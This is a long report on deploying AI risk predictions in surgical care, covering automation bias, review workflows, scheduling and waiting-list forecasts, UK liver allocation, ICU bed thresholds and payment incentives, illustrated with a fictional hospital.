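How much AI helps probably also depends on the task. Sánchez suggests that it helps most when it points to something the clinician can check easily, such as a spot on a scan. Checking a conclusion takes nearly as much work as reaching it independently, and a risk score is closer to a conclusion than to a marked spot. In a trial of difficult written cases, physicians with access to GPT-4, a language model, scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez presents the idea about checking as a hypothesis that no trial has tested. It would explain why clinicians wrongly reject advice as well as why they wrongly accept it.

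Several conditions that people often blame have even less evidence behind them. A run of correct outputs seems likely to lower a clinician's guard, but Dratsch and colleagues showed one to every radiologist in their experiment, so the experiment can't show what difference it made. Rohatgi and Mathur argue that, under time pressure, a team in theatre may have no time to question an AI's output. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that surgeons may passively accept wrong recommendations. These are informed opinions, but none of the results above compares hurried clinicians with unhurried ones, and hurry might just as well lead a surgeon to close an alert without reading it.

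The evidence for loss of skill is one measurement, from colonoscopy. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations done without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of examinations done without AI. Because this compared two short periods, a change in patients or workload could explain some or all of the fall. Rohatgi and Mathur consider some loss of skill inevitable as AI takes over more tasks. But estimating surgical risk is a different skill from spotting a growth on a screen, and the colonoscopy figures can't show whether anaesthetists would lose it. The fictional hospital could find out by asking its anaesthetists to grade a sample of patients without the score before the launch and again a year later.

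## Arranging how clinicians see and check predictions

Surgeons and anaesthetists tend to move their risk estimates towards a number they have seen, even when the number is wrong. Training probably can't remove this tendency, but a hospital can choose who sees a score, when and in what form they see it, and what must happen before it affects care. Most trials of such safeguards tested diagnosis, not surgical risk, but they show how each safeguard can fail.

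### Who sees the score

A hospital can show every surgeon a risk score for every patient. The platform in *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, for example, reports surgical risks on clinicians' mobile devices. Automatic calculation has an advantage over calculators that surgeons fill in themselves, because it includes patients they might not think to check, such as one who looks fit but has poor kidney results. In *Human-Centered Development of an Explainable AI Framework for Real-Time Surgical Risk Surveillance*, Davidson, Ray and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 surgeons and anaesthesiologists at a teaching hospital. Many found the American College of Surgeons' calculator so laborious to fill in that they used it only for patients they already considered high-risk.

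The drawback of direct display is that every surgeon has to learn what the score covers, what it omits and which decisions it may inform. Massachusetts General Hospital chose to train two people instead. Its FLEX score, which Liu, Stone and colleagues, in *Development and multicentre validation of the FLEX score*, built from codes for diagnoses and procedures, predicts death after surgery, readmission within 30 days, length of stay and discharge to somewhere other than home. The process has five steps:

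1. The team runs the model on all operations scheduled for the next 30 days. The output includes the diagnoses and past operations that contributed most to each patient's risk.
2. A research assistant works down the list from the highest risk, stopping at a threshold agreed with the surgeons.
3. The assistant reads each patient's chart, concentrating on those diagnoses and on matters the model doesn't fully capture, such as frailty described in a clinic note or difficulties at home.
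4. The assistant writes a short summary for a practising surgeon whom the department trusts and who knows the model's strengths and limits.
5. That surgeon decides whether to refer the patient to a clinic for frail patients, where specialists in geriatrics, anaesthesia, physiotherapy and nutrition help to prepare them for surgery.

The hospital tried this with four colorectal surgeons for two months and then extended it to more than 30 gastrointestinal surgeons. From May to August 2025, the same surgeon and assistant screened over 2,200 scheduled operations. Each week they narrowed a list of more than 100 patients to about 10 for possible referral.

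Central review prevents some kinds of misuse because most surgeons never work with the raw number. They have little chance to cancel an operation because of it or to get into the habit of closing its alerts. The review also happens before surgery, unlike the telemedicine advice in TECTONICS, so there is time to prepare the patient.

However, the arrangement depends heavily on one surgeon. If that surgeon goes on leave, the hospital may have nobody with both the training and the standing to step in. If the surgeon trusts the model too much, the same mistake can affect the patients of 30 colleagues, who haven't seen the score and so can't object to it. The 90 or more patients a week who aren't on the short list get no human check from this process.

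The team has so far reported how much work the process handles, but not whether patients do better. It gives no complication or death rates, no comparison group, and no count of the patients whom the surgeon referred or whose treatment changed. The hospital is also exploring whether the score can help surgeons choose between open vascular surgery and repair from inside the vessel. That use needs its own evidence, because surgeons choose between these operations partly for reasons that diagnosis codes don't record.

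The fictional hospital could keep the small team but avoid relying on one person by having four named anaesthetists share its 30 reviews a week, which take about ten hours in all. Each week they would also review three randomly chosen patients without a flag, and each month two of them would separately review the same five patients and compare their decisions. The surgeon would receive the score together with the reviewer's note.

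A hospital can also use the score to assign the level of care directly. Kaiser Permanente's *Risk score assigns surgery patients to best level of preoperative counseling* describes a score for this purpose, which the researchers hope will make preparation more consistent. Consistency is a benefit, but nurses need an easy way to move an unexpectedly frail patient up a level.

### Recording an estimate before the score appears

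Nobody can give an independent opinion of a patient's risk after seeing the model's prediction. If the surgeon writes down an estimate first, the hospital can compare the two, and a reviewer can investigate any large gap. For example, if the surgeon chose "under 5%" and the model predicted 28%, the cause may be a blood result that the surgeon hasn't opened or a wrong diagnosis in the record.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a diagnostic system in which the clinician and the AI each assess the case independently, and the AI then writes a synthesis of the two assessments. They tested it in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. For surgical risk, the argument for having clinicians make their own estimate before they see the AI's prediction still rests mainly on reasoning.

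It is hard to get a clinician's own estimate before the score can influence it. Several clinicians told Davidson and colleagues that they form a first view of whether to operate while reading the chart, before they meet the patient. If the chart included a score, they would see it before forming that view. The fictional hospital cannot get an independent estimate from the reviewing anaesthetist either, because she knows that nearly every patient on her list scored above 20%. It therefore asks the surgeon for an estimate at booking, before the blood results are in and the score exists. The surgeon picks one of four bands (under 5%, 5–10%, 10–20% or over 20%), which takes about 15 seconds.

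Some surgeons will pick the same band for every patient. A monthly count of each surgeon's choices will show this quickly, and the hospital can then either ask those surgeons to take the question seriously or drop it. Surgeons who have committed to an estimate may also feel obliged to defend it, which would increase under-reliance on the prediction. Promising not to grade surgeons on their estimates should help, as should a form that lets them revise an estimate without explaining why the first one was wrong.

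### What to show beside the number

In *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026) warn that a probability with two decimal places can look more certain than the data justify. "About 28 in 100 patients with records like this" is better than "27.86%". The display can also show the hospital's own results, for example that 54 of the last 200 patients with scores between 25% and 30% had a major complication. In a group of 200, chance variation alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 33%.

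A range like this can confuse people. The 28% is the estimated chance that this patient will have a complication, and the range shows how uncertain that estimate is. Someone in a hurry may read "21% to 33%" as the best and worst cases for this patient. The range also doesn't account for facts missing from her record, which may matter more than either kind of uncertainty.

Clinicians don't always discount advice that comes with a warning. In the 2023 experiment on knee ligament injuries, clinicians read the same scans with and without AI, in random order and at least 14 days apart. The display showed a confidence level and a coloured bar with each AI diagnosis. Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians correct and incorrect examples and told them not to depend on the AI, particularly when its confidence was low. Yet when the display showed only 25% confidence, the clinicians were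 less accurate with the AI than without it. Across all the scans the AI got wrong, clinicians who were right without the AI were wrong with it about a quarter of the time.

Explanations have a mixed record too. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of these, researchers reported better understanding or accuracy. In 22, including some of the same studies, they found that the format mattered, and that some styles added mental effort or led users to trust the AI too much. JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that explanations did not offset the harm in the 2023 vignette study of biased models.

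The usual explanation for a complication score is a list of the facts that contributed most to it. A reviewer who sees "heart failure" on the list can check the patient's record for that diagnosis in about two minutes. The list can't show which facts are missing or what to treat, and the hospital can state both limits in one line under it.

### Training and prompts

AI can mislead physicians even after they have been trained to check its output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

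Physicians who received only correct AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), averaged over six cases. If the wrong advice lowered scores only in the three cases that contained it, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Physicians could choose whether to use the AI, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted it.

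The trial didn't include untrained physicians, who might have done worse, so it doesn't show that training is useless. But a hospital whose only safeguard is a training day should expect its physicians to follow some wrong AI advice.

The same group then tested a prompt that appears beside the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, describes a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. Each worked through six cases with the option of using ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained clinically significant errors in three of the cases. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The ratings were averages of assessments by three other language models.

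In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the physicians with the prompts scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, although the true effect could be small. The result covers both parts of the prompt together, so it can't show whether the general accuracy figure helped or only the light did. It also averages cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong.

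A surgical version would need a second source to determine which light to show. The fictional hospital could calculate a free score such as SORT for the same patient and show amber when one method puts the patient in a much higher risk group than the other. Because SORT predicts death rather than complications, the analyst would compare risk groups instead of percentages. But both methods may be wrong about the same patient. If neither includes frailty, a frail patient can get a green light, and the reviewer may then check less carefully than with no light at all. The hospital should therefore test the prompt on past cases before showing it to reviewers. It should use amber to request a check, but never let reviewers skip a check because the light is green.

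### Patients outside the model's scope

Clinicians often follow a doubtful output despite a warning, so withholding the output may be safer. In the knee experiment, the AI's diagnosis was more likely to mislead than to help on 16 of the 200 scans. The researchers estimated that withholding it for those scans would have reduced the cases in which the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one from 132 to 77, while the cases in which it corrected a mistake would have fallen only from 833 to 806. They used the same readings to choose the scans and to estimate the benefit, so the strategy would probably work less well on new scans.

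*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) studied outcomes closer to surgical risk: death, intensive care admission and readmission. The study used hospital data to simulate clinicians working with a model, while a second model hid predictions that were likely to be wrong. When the first model was better than the clinicians, hiding those predictions improved their combined accuracy without reducing fairness between patient groups. When the clinicians were better, their judgement alone was often as fair or fairer. Because the clinicians were simulated, the study can't show how a real anaesthetist would react to a hidden prediction.

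On a crowded work list, a patient without a score looks the same as a low-risk patient, because neither has a flag. A clinician may well take the missing flag to mean low risk. So when the fictional hospital withholds the score for oesophagectomy, the screen reads "No score: not tested for this operation. Review needed", and the software adds the patient to the anaesthetists' list. The hospital can do the same when an essential blood result is missing.

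A fixed rule based on the use statement is easier to check than a second model that decides which predictions to hide, but somebody has to keep the rule up to date. If the coding department renames a procedure, patients outside the scope may start to receive scores again, so the IT team tests the rule after every change to the codes.

### Overrides and the mandatory click

At the fictional hospital, a clinician can override the score by requesting a review for a patient without a flag or cancelling the review of a patient who has one. Requesting a review needs no justification, because the worst likely result is 20 wasted minutes. To cancel one, a consultant has to write down the fact that makes it unnecessary, such as "kidney result came from a damaged sample; repeat test normal", and not just "clinical judgement".

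If clinicians have to explain themselves only when they disagree with a score, agreeing becomes the easier option. Administrators can require clinicians who accept a flag to record what they checked and what changed as a result. The model's named owner should also review the reasons clinicians give for overriding it every month. Five overrides in a month that mention damaged samples, for example, suggest a problem in the laboratory data feed that no single consultant would have noticed.

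Researchers know little about whether writing a reason improves the decision. Strong and colleagues found only 26 studies of treatment decisions and planning. Six of those measured whether decisions or actions changed or were safer, and only some of the six looked at overrides. The reasons are useful for finding faults in the model even if writing them doesn't help the clinician.

Requiring clinicians to tick a box that says "I have considered this prediction and used my own judgement" before going on does not show whether they did so. A clinician who has read the chart for 20 minutes leaves the same tick as one who has looked at the screen for two seconds, so an administrator cannot tell from 1,500 ticks how often clinicians considered the prediction carefully. Many hospitals would still be tempted to use the box because it is simpler, costs little and produces a complete record.

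A clinician can tick the box in good faith and still be wrong. After the knee experiment, the researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians about how they had used the AI. All 20 denied that it had misled them, although automation bias accounted for nearly half the errors clinicians made with the AI. A tick is therefore poor evidence that legally required human oversight took place. Making it mandatory can also shift blame onto clinicians without giving them any time to check the prediction.

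An entry is better evidence that a clinician checked a prediction if it includes details she would probably have to look up, such as the name and date of a test she compared with the model's input. People can copy and paste these details too, so the owner compares a few entries with the charts each month.

### A second surgeon before a refusal

Under the use statement, surgeons may not refuse an operation because of a score, but they may consider the risk of surgery. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, and a surgeon may refuse because of the score without realizing it. The fictional hospital therefore asks for a second surgeon's opinion whenever a surgeon is inclined not to offer a flagged patient an operation.

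The second surgeon reads the record and meets the patient before learning the score or the first surgeon's view. He writes a recommendation and describes what he expects over the next year with the operation and without it. The two surgeons then compare their assessments. If both advise against surgery, their reason has to make sense without the score. If they disagree, specialists from several fields meet to discuss the case, and the patient hears both opinions.

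*Frailty Screening and Multidisciplinary “Surgical Pause” Can Define Who Proceeds to Surgery* (DuCoin, 2026) presents an article by Baldacchino and colleagues on a related approach, in which frailty screening leads to a pause while several specialties consider surgery and its alternatives. This is attractive because clinicians discuss a worrying score instead of letting it settle the question. But a pause can become a refusal if nobody ends it, particularly when a tumour is growing, so the hospital gives the second surgeon a limit of five working days.

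The hospital assigns the second surgeon by rota, because two surgeons who trained together may be similarly cautious, or one may not want to contradict the other. A surgeon can still avoid the review by describing the operation so bleakly that the patient declines it. The hospital therefore also counts the flagged patients who decline, and a nurse phones some of them to ask which options the surgeon explained.

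A more serious objection is that only refusing surgery creates extra work. On a busy day, a surgeon may find it easier to operate on a patient who would be better off without surgery than to arrange a second opinion. The patient or any member of the team can therefore ask for the same review of a plan to operate. This only partly solves the problem, because a junior nurse may hesitate to question a surgeon's plan.

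### How much time the checks take

The figures below are assumptions for the fictional hospital. They are in addition to the 500 hours a year for reviewing flagged patients, which already include the time to check the list of contributing facts.

| Check | Assumed workload | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's estimate at booking | 15 seconds for each of 10,000 patients | 42 |
| Checks on the reviewers | Three unflagged patients a week and five duplicate reviews a month, 20 minutes each | 70 |
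| Patients outside the model's scope | 20 minutes for each of 60 oesophagectomies | 20 |
| Overrides | One minute for each of 150 reasons, and an hour a month to read them | 15 |
| Second surgeon | 45 minutes for each of 40 patients | 30 |

The total is 177 hours, about a third more than the reviews alone. A hospital that can't find the time for everything should keep the scope rule and the second surgeon. Together they take 50 hours and protect patients who could otherwise go without a review or an operation. The estimate at booking is easier to drop, because its benefit is less certain and it takes a little time from every surgeon.

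### From flag to decision: a frail patient with a 28% score

An 81-year-old woman has cancer on the right side of her colon that has not spread. She lives alone and walks with a stick. Her surgeon recommends removing that part of the colon, books the operation for four weeks later and picks the 10–20% band on the booking form.

Three days later she attends the preoperative clinic. Once her blood results are in, the model gives a score of 28%, and the software adds her to the anaesthetists' list. The screen shows "about 28 in 100" and lists anaemia, heart failure and a recent hospital stay as the main contributors to the score.

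A senior anaesthetist reviews the patient that week and finds that the heart failure entry dates from an emergency visit six years ago and that a later heart scan was normal. The clinic corrects the record and reruns the model, which now gives 25%. The anaesthetist then asks about things the model leaves out. The patient has lost 6 kg since the spring, needs her arms to get out of a chair, and no longer does her own shopping. The clinicians Davidson and colleagues interviewed considered frailty, daily functioning and recent weight loss highly influential, but said hospital records don't capture them reliably.

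The anaesthetist has no formula for how much frailty adds to the risk, so she writes "about 1 in 4, probably higher because of frailty" rather than inventing a new percentage. Before the patient goes home, the clinic books an iron infusion for the anaemia, a first physiotherapy session and an appointment with a dietician. The operation is still three weeks away, so nobody needs to postpone it.

The surgeon reads the note and begins to doubt whether he should operate. Because he is now inclined to refuse a flagged patient, she goes to a second surgeon on the rota, who sees her without knowing the score. The second surgeon recommends surgery because he expects the tumour to block her bowel within the year if she leaves it alone, and an emergency operation would then be more dangerous than a planned one. He adds that treating her symptoms without surgery would be reasonable if she wanted to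 avoid hospital.

The first surgeon then talks to the patient and her daughter. He explains both options and the risk of about 1 in 4. The patient tells him that she is less afraid of dying than of ending up in a nursing home. He tells her that the model doesn't predict that. He says that patients as frail as she is often need weeks of rehabilitation and that some never get home, but that he can't give her a reliable number. Participants in Davidson and colleagues' study knew that such information can lead a patient to decline surgery. The patient thinks about it for two days and chooses the operation, with a limit on how long she would accept intensive care.

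The surgeon records the decision:

| Entry | What the surgeon writes |
|---|---|
| Estimate before the score | 10–20% |
| Score | 28%; 25% after removal of an incorrect heart failure diagnosis |
| Facts the model leaves out | Weight loss, difficulty standing, help needed with shopping |
| Second surgeon | Recommends surgery after preparation; did not know the score |
| Options discussed | Planned surgery; treatment of symptoms without surgery |
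| What matters most to the patient | Living in her own home |
| Decision | Surgery on the original date, with iron, physiotherapy and dietary advice beforehand |
| Limits on treatment | If she still needs a ventilator after seven days, the team discusses with her daughter whether to continue |

If she changes her mind before the operation, the surgeon updates the last two rows, and she doesn't need anyone's approval to cancel.

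## Using predictions for schedules, waiting lists and beds

### How a forecast becomes a clinical decision

The frail patient with colon cancer now has a date for her operation, but the scheduling office can still move it. Suppose its software predicts that the operation will take three and a half hours and that she will need two nights in intensive care. A scheduler who wants to fit more patients into the day gives her slot to two people with shorter operations, and a bed manager with a full unit welcomes the change. The scheduler postpones her operation by five weeks without any surgeon deciding that her tumour can wait that long, and the record shows only a change of schedule.

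Among US hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% in 2023 to 67% in 2024, according to ASTP/ONC. Scheduling models get less outside scrutiny than clinical ones. *How Patients Distinguish Between Clinical and Administrative Predictive Models in Health Care* (2024) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration does not regulate software for managing a hospital unless the agency considers serious harm to health likely.

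Patients are warier of administrative models than of clinical ones. In a 2021 survey of 1,488 US adults reported in the same paper, 55.8% were comfortable with a model that diagnoses strokes in an emergency, and 36.6% with one that predicts missed appointments. A hospital can't assume that a regulator has checked its scheduling software, so each forecast needs its own use statement.

### Operation length

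The best evidence on forecasts of operating time is a randomised trial run in 2018. *Effect of a Predictive Model on Planned Surgical Duration Accuracy* (Strömblad, Baxter-King and colleagues, 2021) reports the results for 683 patients having bowel or gynaecological surgery at a US cancer centre. Schedulers had a machine-learning forecast the day before surgery for one group of patients but not for the control group. The average error in predicted operating time was 49.5 minutes in the forecast group and 59.3 minutes in the control group. Patients whose operation followed another waited 16.3 minutes in the presurgical area in the forecast group, compared with 49.4 minutes in the control group. The gap between operations was nearly the same in both groups.

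Waits fell by 33 minutes while the error fell by only 10, probably because the next patient has to wait when a forecast is too short but not when it is too long. A model that mainly corrects forecasts that are too short can therefore cut waits by much more than it cuts the average error.

Strömblad and colleagues used forecasts for patients who already had a surgery date. They showed that forecasts can improve the timing of a day's operations, but they did not test using forecasts weeks earlier to choose who gets a slot.

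Later models are more accurate, but researchers have mostly tested them on past cases. In *Development and evaluation of an operative case length prediction model*, the new model's average error was 39.6 minutes, compared with 51.8 for the model built into the hospital's record system. About 22% of operations had no historical average. For these, the new model was off by more than 30 minutes 65% of the time, and the built-in model 71%. *Percentages of Surgical Procedure Combinations That Were Performed Just Once or Twice*, a study of Florida hospitals, argues that because of rare combinations of procedures, software generally can't schedule operations in advance using past data alone.

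Collecting more facts about each patient may not improve estimates of operating time. In *Accuracy of operative time prediction in endometriosis surgery*, a small randomised trial without machine learning, surgeons who had the most preoperative information did not estimate operating times better than those who had less. *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms for Predicting Spine Surgery Duration* found that the surgeon's identity was the most influential predictor. The models in that study had lower errors than the surgeons' estimates, but the researchers did not test whether using the models would reduce overtime.

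Software can also choose patients whose operations fit the time available each day. In a simulation of hip and knee replacements by Lex (2025), schedules built on machine-learning forecasts beat those built on average operating times in 97.1% of comparisons, with significantly less overtime, when the software could choose from at least a month's worth of waiting patients. The result assumes a waiting list full enough to give the software plenty of choice.

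That freedom to choose can also lead to harm. Suppose a theatre at the fictional hospital is open for 480 minutes, and most hip replacements take 115 minutes including cleaning, so four of them take 460 minutes. A heavier patient with a previous hip fracture has a forecast of 190 minutes. If she goes on the list, only two of the others fit and an hour goes unused. Software that fills the day as tightly as possible will pass her over every week in which four shorter operations are available.

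The fictional hospital therefore has clinicians set the order of patients first, and uses the forecast of operation length only to decide start times and how many patients fit. If a patient is delayed once only because her operation is expected to be long, she gets the first slot on the next suitable day. For rare operations, the hospital uses the surgeon's estimate instead of the model's.

People can also misuse these forecasts. Researchers worry that surgeons and schedulers often change the predicted surgery time, either because they don't trust the model or because a shorter time lets them fit in another case (Medical Xpress, 2024). Some changes will be right, since a surgeon may know that scar tissue will slow her down. The hospital can keep the original forecast, the changed figure and the reason, then compare both figures with the actual time so that it doesn't blame the model for errors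 people introduced.

### Missed appointments

A clinic that expects some patients to miss appointments may book two people into one slot. Suppose two patients each have a 40% chance of missing their preoperative appointment. If their decisions are independent, both will attend 36% of the time. Two patients with a 5% chance each will both attend about 90% of the time. Software that tries to reduce waiting and idle time will therefore double-book the first pair. But each patient in that pair is still more likely than not to attend, and one who does has a 60% chance of sharing the slot.

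Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied this effect at a large specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. With state-of-the-art scheduling methods, Black patients waited about 30% longer than the others. The harm came from how the software used the forecasts and could occur even if they were accurate, so checking their accuracy by patient group would not reveal it.

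To fix this, they changed the software's goal from minimising everyone's total waiting time to minimising the waiting time of the racial group expected to wait longest. This removed the gap at a similar overall cost. Methods that ignored race could not achieve both, so deleting race from the software's data is unlikely to fix the problem. These results come from simulations and one clinic's records, so a clinic with a different pattern of missed appointments could get different figures.

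The forecast may also help cause the missed appointments it predicts. Samorani warns in *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling* that bad experiences in the waiting room may make patients less engaged and lead them to miss more appointments.

A surgical patient who gives up after waiting 90 minutes and goes home without her blood test may lose her operating date. Double-booking an operating slot would be worse, because a patient who has fasted and arranged care for her children could arrive to find no theatre free. The fictional hospital bans this. In its clinics, staff use the forecast to decide whom to phone, and they offer transport or a different time. When a clinic has to overbook, it picks the double slots at random and compares waits by group. Both patients will turn up more often than if the clinic used the forecast to pick the slots, but the hospital accepts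 some extra waiting so that the same patients don't bear it every time.

### Waiting lists

Some NHS hospitals have used commercial software to rank patients waiting for planned surgery by predicted risk. There is little independent evidence that this prevents harm. A fall in emergency admissions after a hospital starts ranking patients would not show that the ranking worked, because shorter lists or extra operating theatres could also explain it. A hospital could test the ranking better by introducing it in randomly chosen specialties and recording what happened to the patients who moved down the list as well as those who moved up.

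The fictional hospital's complication score would be a poor basis for ranking patients on the waiting list. A high score could be a reason to operate early, before the patient gets weaker, or later, after she has had time to prepare. The score does not estimate how waiting would affect her, and the use statement forbids ranking patients by it. A more suitable model would predict harm from waiting, such as an emergency admission within three months.

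Even that model would leave some patients waiting indefinitely. Suppose the hip surgeons operate on ten patients a week, ten new patients join the list each week and 100 are already waiting. A 50-year-old whose hip keeps him awake has almost no risk of an emergency admission. If every new patient ranks above him, he will never have his operation, even though the list isn't growing.

### The UK Transplant Benefit Score

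Liver transplantation is the best-documented NHS example of how a ranking can disadvantage a group. Since March 2018, a computer has offered most livers from donors who died of brain injury to the patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score anywhere in the UK. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that before then, livers went to centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose recipients by estimated need.

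NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from 2021, defines the score as the difference between two estimates:

benefit = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list

The score therefore includes an estimate of what would happen without the operation, which surgical risk scores lack. The critics object to the five-year period.

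A 65-year-old might live for one year without a liver transplant and 12 years with one, while a 35-year-old might live for three years without one and 35 with one. The transplant would add 11 years to the older patient's life and 32 to the younger patient's. If only the first five years count, the older patient gains four years and the younger one gains two, so the older patient gets the liver.

Real scores show this pattern. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, says the five-year limit on predicted survival underestimates the benefit for younger people, and quotes a modelling study that found the algorithm prioritises older patients. The study used data from a Scottish transplant unit, where the median predicted benefit was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 days for those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups' liver disease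 was equally severe. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same for both groups (1,599 and 1,573 days) because of the limit. Predicted survival without a transplant was 263 days for the older group and 861 days for the younger.

The choice of outcome also matters. The score counts days alive and ignores what those days are like, so a patient's suffering adds to it only if that suffering also predicts death. One transplant recipient told charities about waiting more than three years and being too ill to work by the second year.

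In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), Attia, Rowe and colleagues called for more transparency so that patients and clinicians could understand the basis for decisions.

The official argument for the scheme starts with the shortage of livers. The British Liver Trust, which supported NHS Blood and Transplant's later review, explains that the NHS considered three aims: treating the sickest first, getting the longest use from each liver, and adding the most life compared with no transplant. Under each aim, a different patient would get the liver. The NHS chose the third as a compromise between the other two.

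A short limit was also practical. Few patients are still on the list after two years, so the statisticians had little real data on survival without a transplant beyond that point. When they updated the score, they filled the gap with an estimated survival curve that drew on other registries. A 20-year limit would depend even more on assumptions. It would also move the 65-year-old in the example behind the 35-year-old, although the older patient is likely to die first. People would disagree about whether that is fairer, and more data wouldn't settle the disagreement.

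NHS Blood and Transplant expected the scheme to reduce deaths on the waiting list, but the evidence for this is mixed. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that the share of patients who died or became too ill for the list within a year of joining it was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. The comparison is hard to interpret because the pandemic disrupted both the scheme and the list. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly.

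According to the same review, when new kidney and pancreas allocation schemes went live in September 2019, an untested change also reached the liver scheme. It affected how many patients appeared as candidates for a liver, and staff removed it after eight days. Anyone who runs several allocation systems could face a similar problem.

The official review has moved a long way towards the critics' position. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the review's draft report in September 2025, cites recommendations that the new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable, that its measure of need should include quality of life, and that patients should have an appeals process straight away. The charity also points out that adjustments already agreed had not been implemented for more than five years. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the committee had finished and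 that implementation would follow. One of the two people leading it, Ian Rowe, is a co-author of the 2023 letter. A better score has been agreed but is not yet in use, and the earlier delays are a reason to watch the timetable.

A hospital that plans to rank its own patients can run the proposed score on last year's waiting list before launch and see which groups would have moved back. It can then change the outcome the score predicts and the time limit, and run it again. If the order changes much, clinicians and patients should choose between the versions, because the software can't determine which one to use.

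### Intensive care beds

Forecasts are most useful for planning beds when a hospital adds them up across patients. Suppose each of next week's 40 surgical patients has a 10% chance of needing intensive care. The expected number is four, but a unit that keeps four beds for them will run short in more than a third of such weeks. With six beds, it will run short in about one week in ten. A manager can staff the unit on this basis without deciding anything about a particular patient.

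Deciding who gets a bed is harder, because a mistake in one direction costs something quite different from a mistake in the other. A patient who goes to intensive care without needing it takes up nurses and perhaps somebody else's bed. One who goes to an ordinary ward and deteriorates there may die or suffer lasting harm before staff notice. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients will need intensive care, and the hospital compares two thresholds:

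| Threshold | Sent to intensive care | Of these, did not need it | Needed it but went to a ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Lower | 50 | 32 | 2 |

The lower threshold catches three more patients who need intensive care than the higher one, but it also leads to 17 more unnecessary stays, or about six for each extra patient caught. A manager who only counts mistakes would choose the higher threshold, which leads to 20 rather than 34. The lower one may still be worth using in a quiet month. When the unit is full, though, the 17 extra stays could mean 17 cancelled operations, some for patients who are just as ill. Intensive care doctors and surgeons should therefore agree in advance on one threshold for normal weeks and another for full ones, so that bed managers don't have to improvise on the day.

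The figures depend on knowing who needed intensive care, but the hospital's records show only who went there. If one surgeon has always sent his patients to intensive care as a precaution, a hospital that uses a model fitted to those records will reserve beds for his patients and leave fewer for a colleague's.

A hospital that wants to maximise its number of operations may also be tempted to put a patient with a long predicted stay last, because one patient who needs a bed for five nights displaces five who need it for one night each. At the fictional hospital, managers can use the forecast to find her a bed earlier or move her operation to a quieter week, within the surgeon's time limit. They can't use it to put her behind a patient with the same clinical priority. If she loses her bed on the day of the operation, she has first claim on the next one.

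### Payment and published results

Some hospitals have a financial reason to avoid patients with long predicted stays. Under episode-based payment, an insurer sets one price for an operation and the care that follows, so the hospital gains if it spends less. In January 2026 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began a compulsory scheme of this kind, the Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM), for selected hospitals. TEAM covers five groups of operations, including joint replacement and major bowel surgery, and care for 30 days after discharge. A hospital can earn money if its costs stay below a target price and may owe money if they exceed it.

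Suppose Medicare's target for a bowel operation is $30,000 and a model predicts that one patient's care will cost $45,000. Medicare adjusts its targets for patients' health, so her target might be $36,000, which still leaves an expected loss of $9,000. The hospital could spend $1,000 preparing her for surgery in the hope of avoiding a complication, which is what such a scheme should encourage. It could also find reasons not to operate, which the forecast makes easier because the hospital can use it to identify expensive patients before treating them.

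Published results for individual surgeons can have a similar effect. For example, a surgeon might operate on 100 patients a year, of whom 95 have a 1% risk of death and five have a 20% risk. On average, about two die. If he turns away the five, about one dies, and his published death rate falls by about half even though his surgery has not improved.

Adjusting the results for risk removes much of this incentive, because a surgeon who takes on the five patients is compared against a higher expected number of deaths. But if the risk model leaves out a factor such as frailty, surgeons still have a reason to avoid patients who have it. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because patients whom a surgeon turns away do not appear in the surgeon's results.

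### Rules for the scheduling office

The fictional hospital keeps financial forecasts away from anyone who decides whether or when a patient has surgery. After patients are discharged, finance staff see costs by type of operation, without patients' names. They can use these figures to argue for more physiotherapists, but they can't send a surgeon a list of patients whose operations are likely to lose the hospital money.

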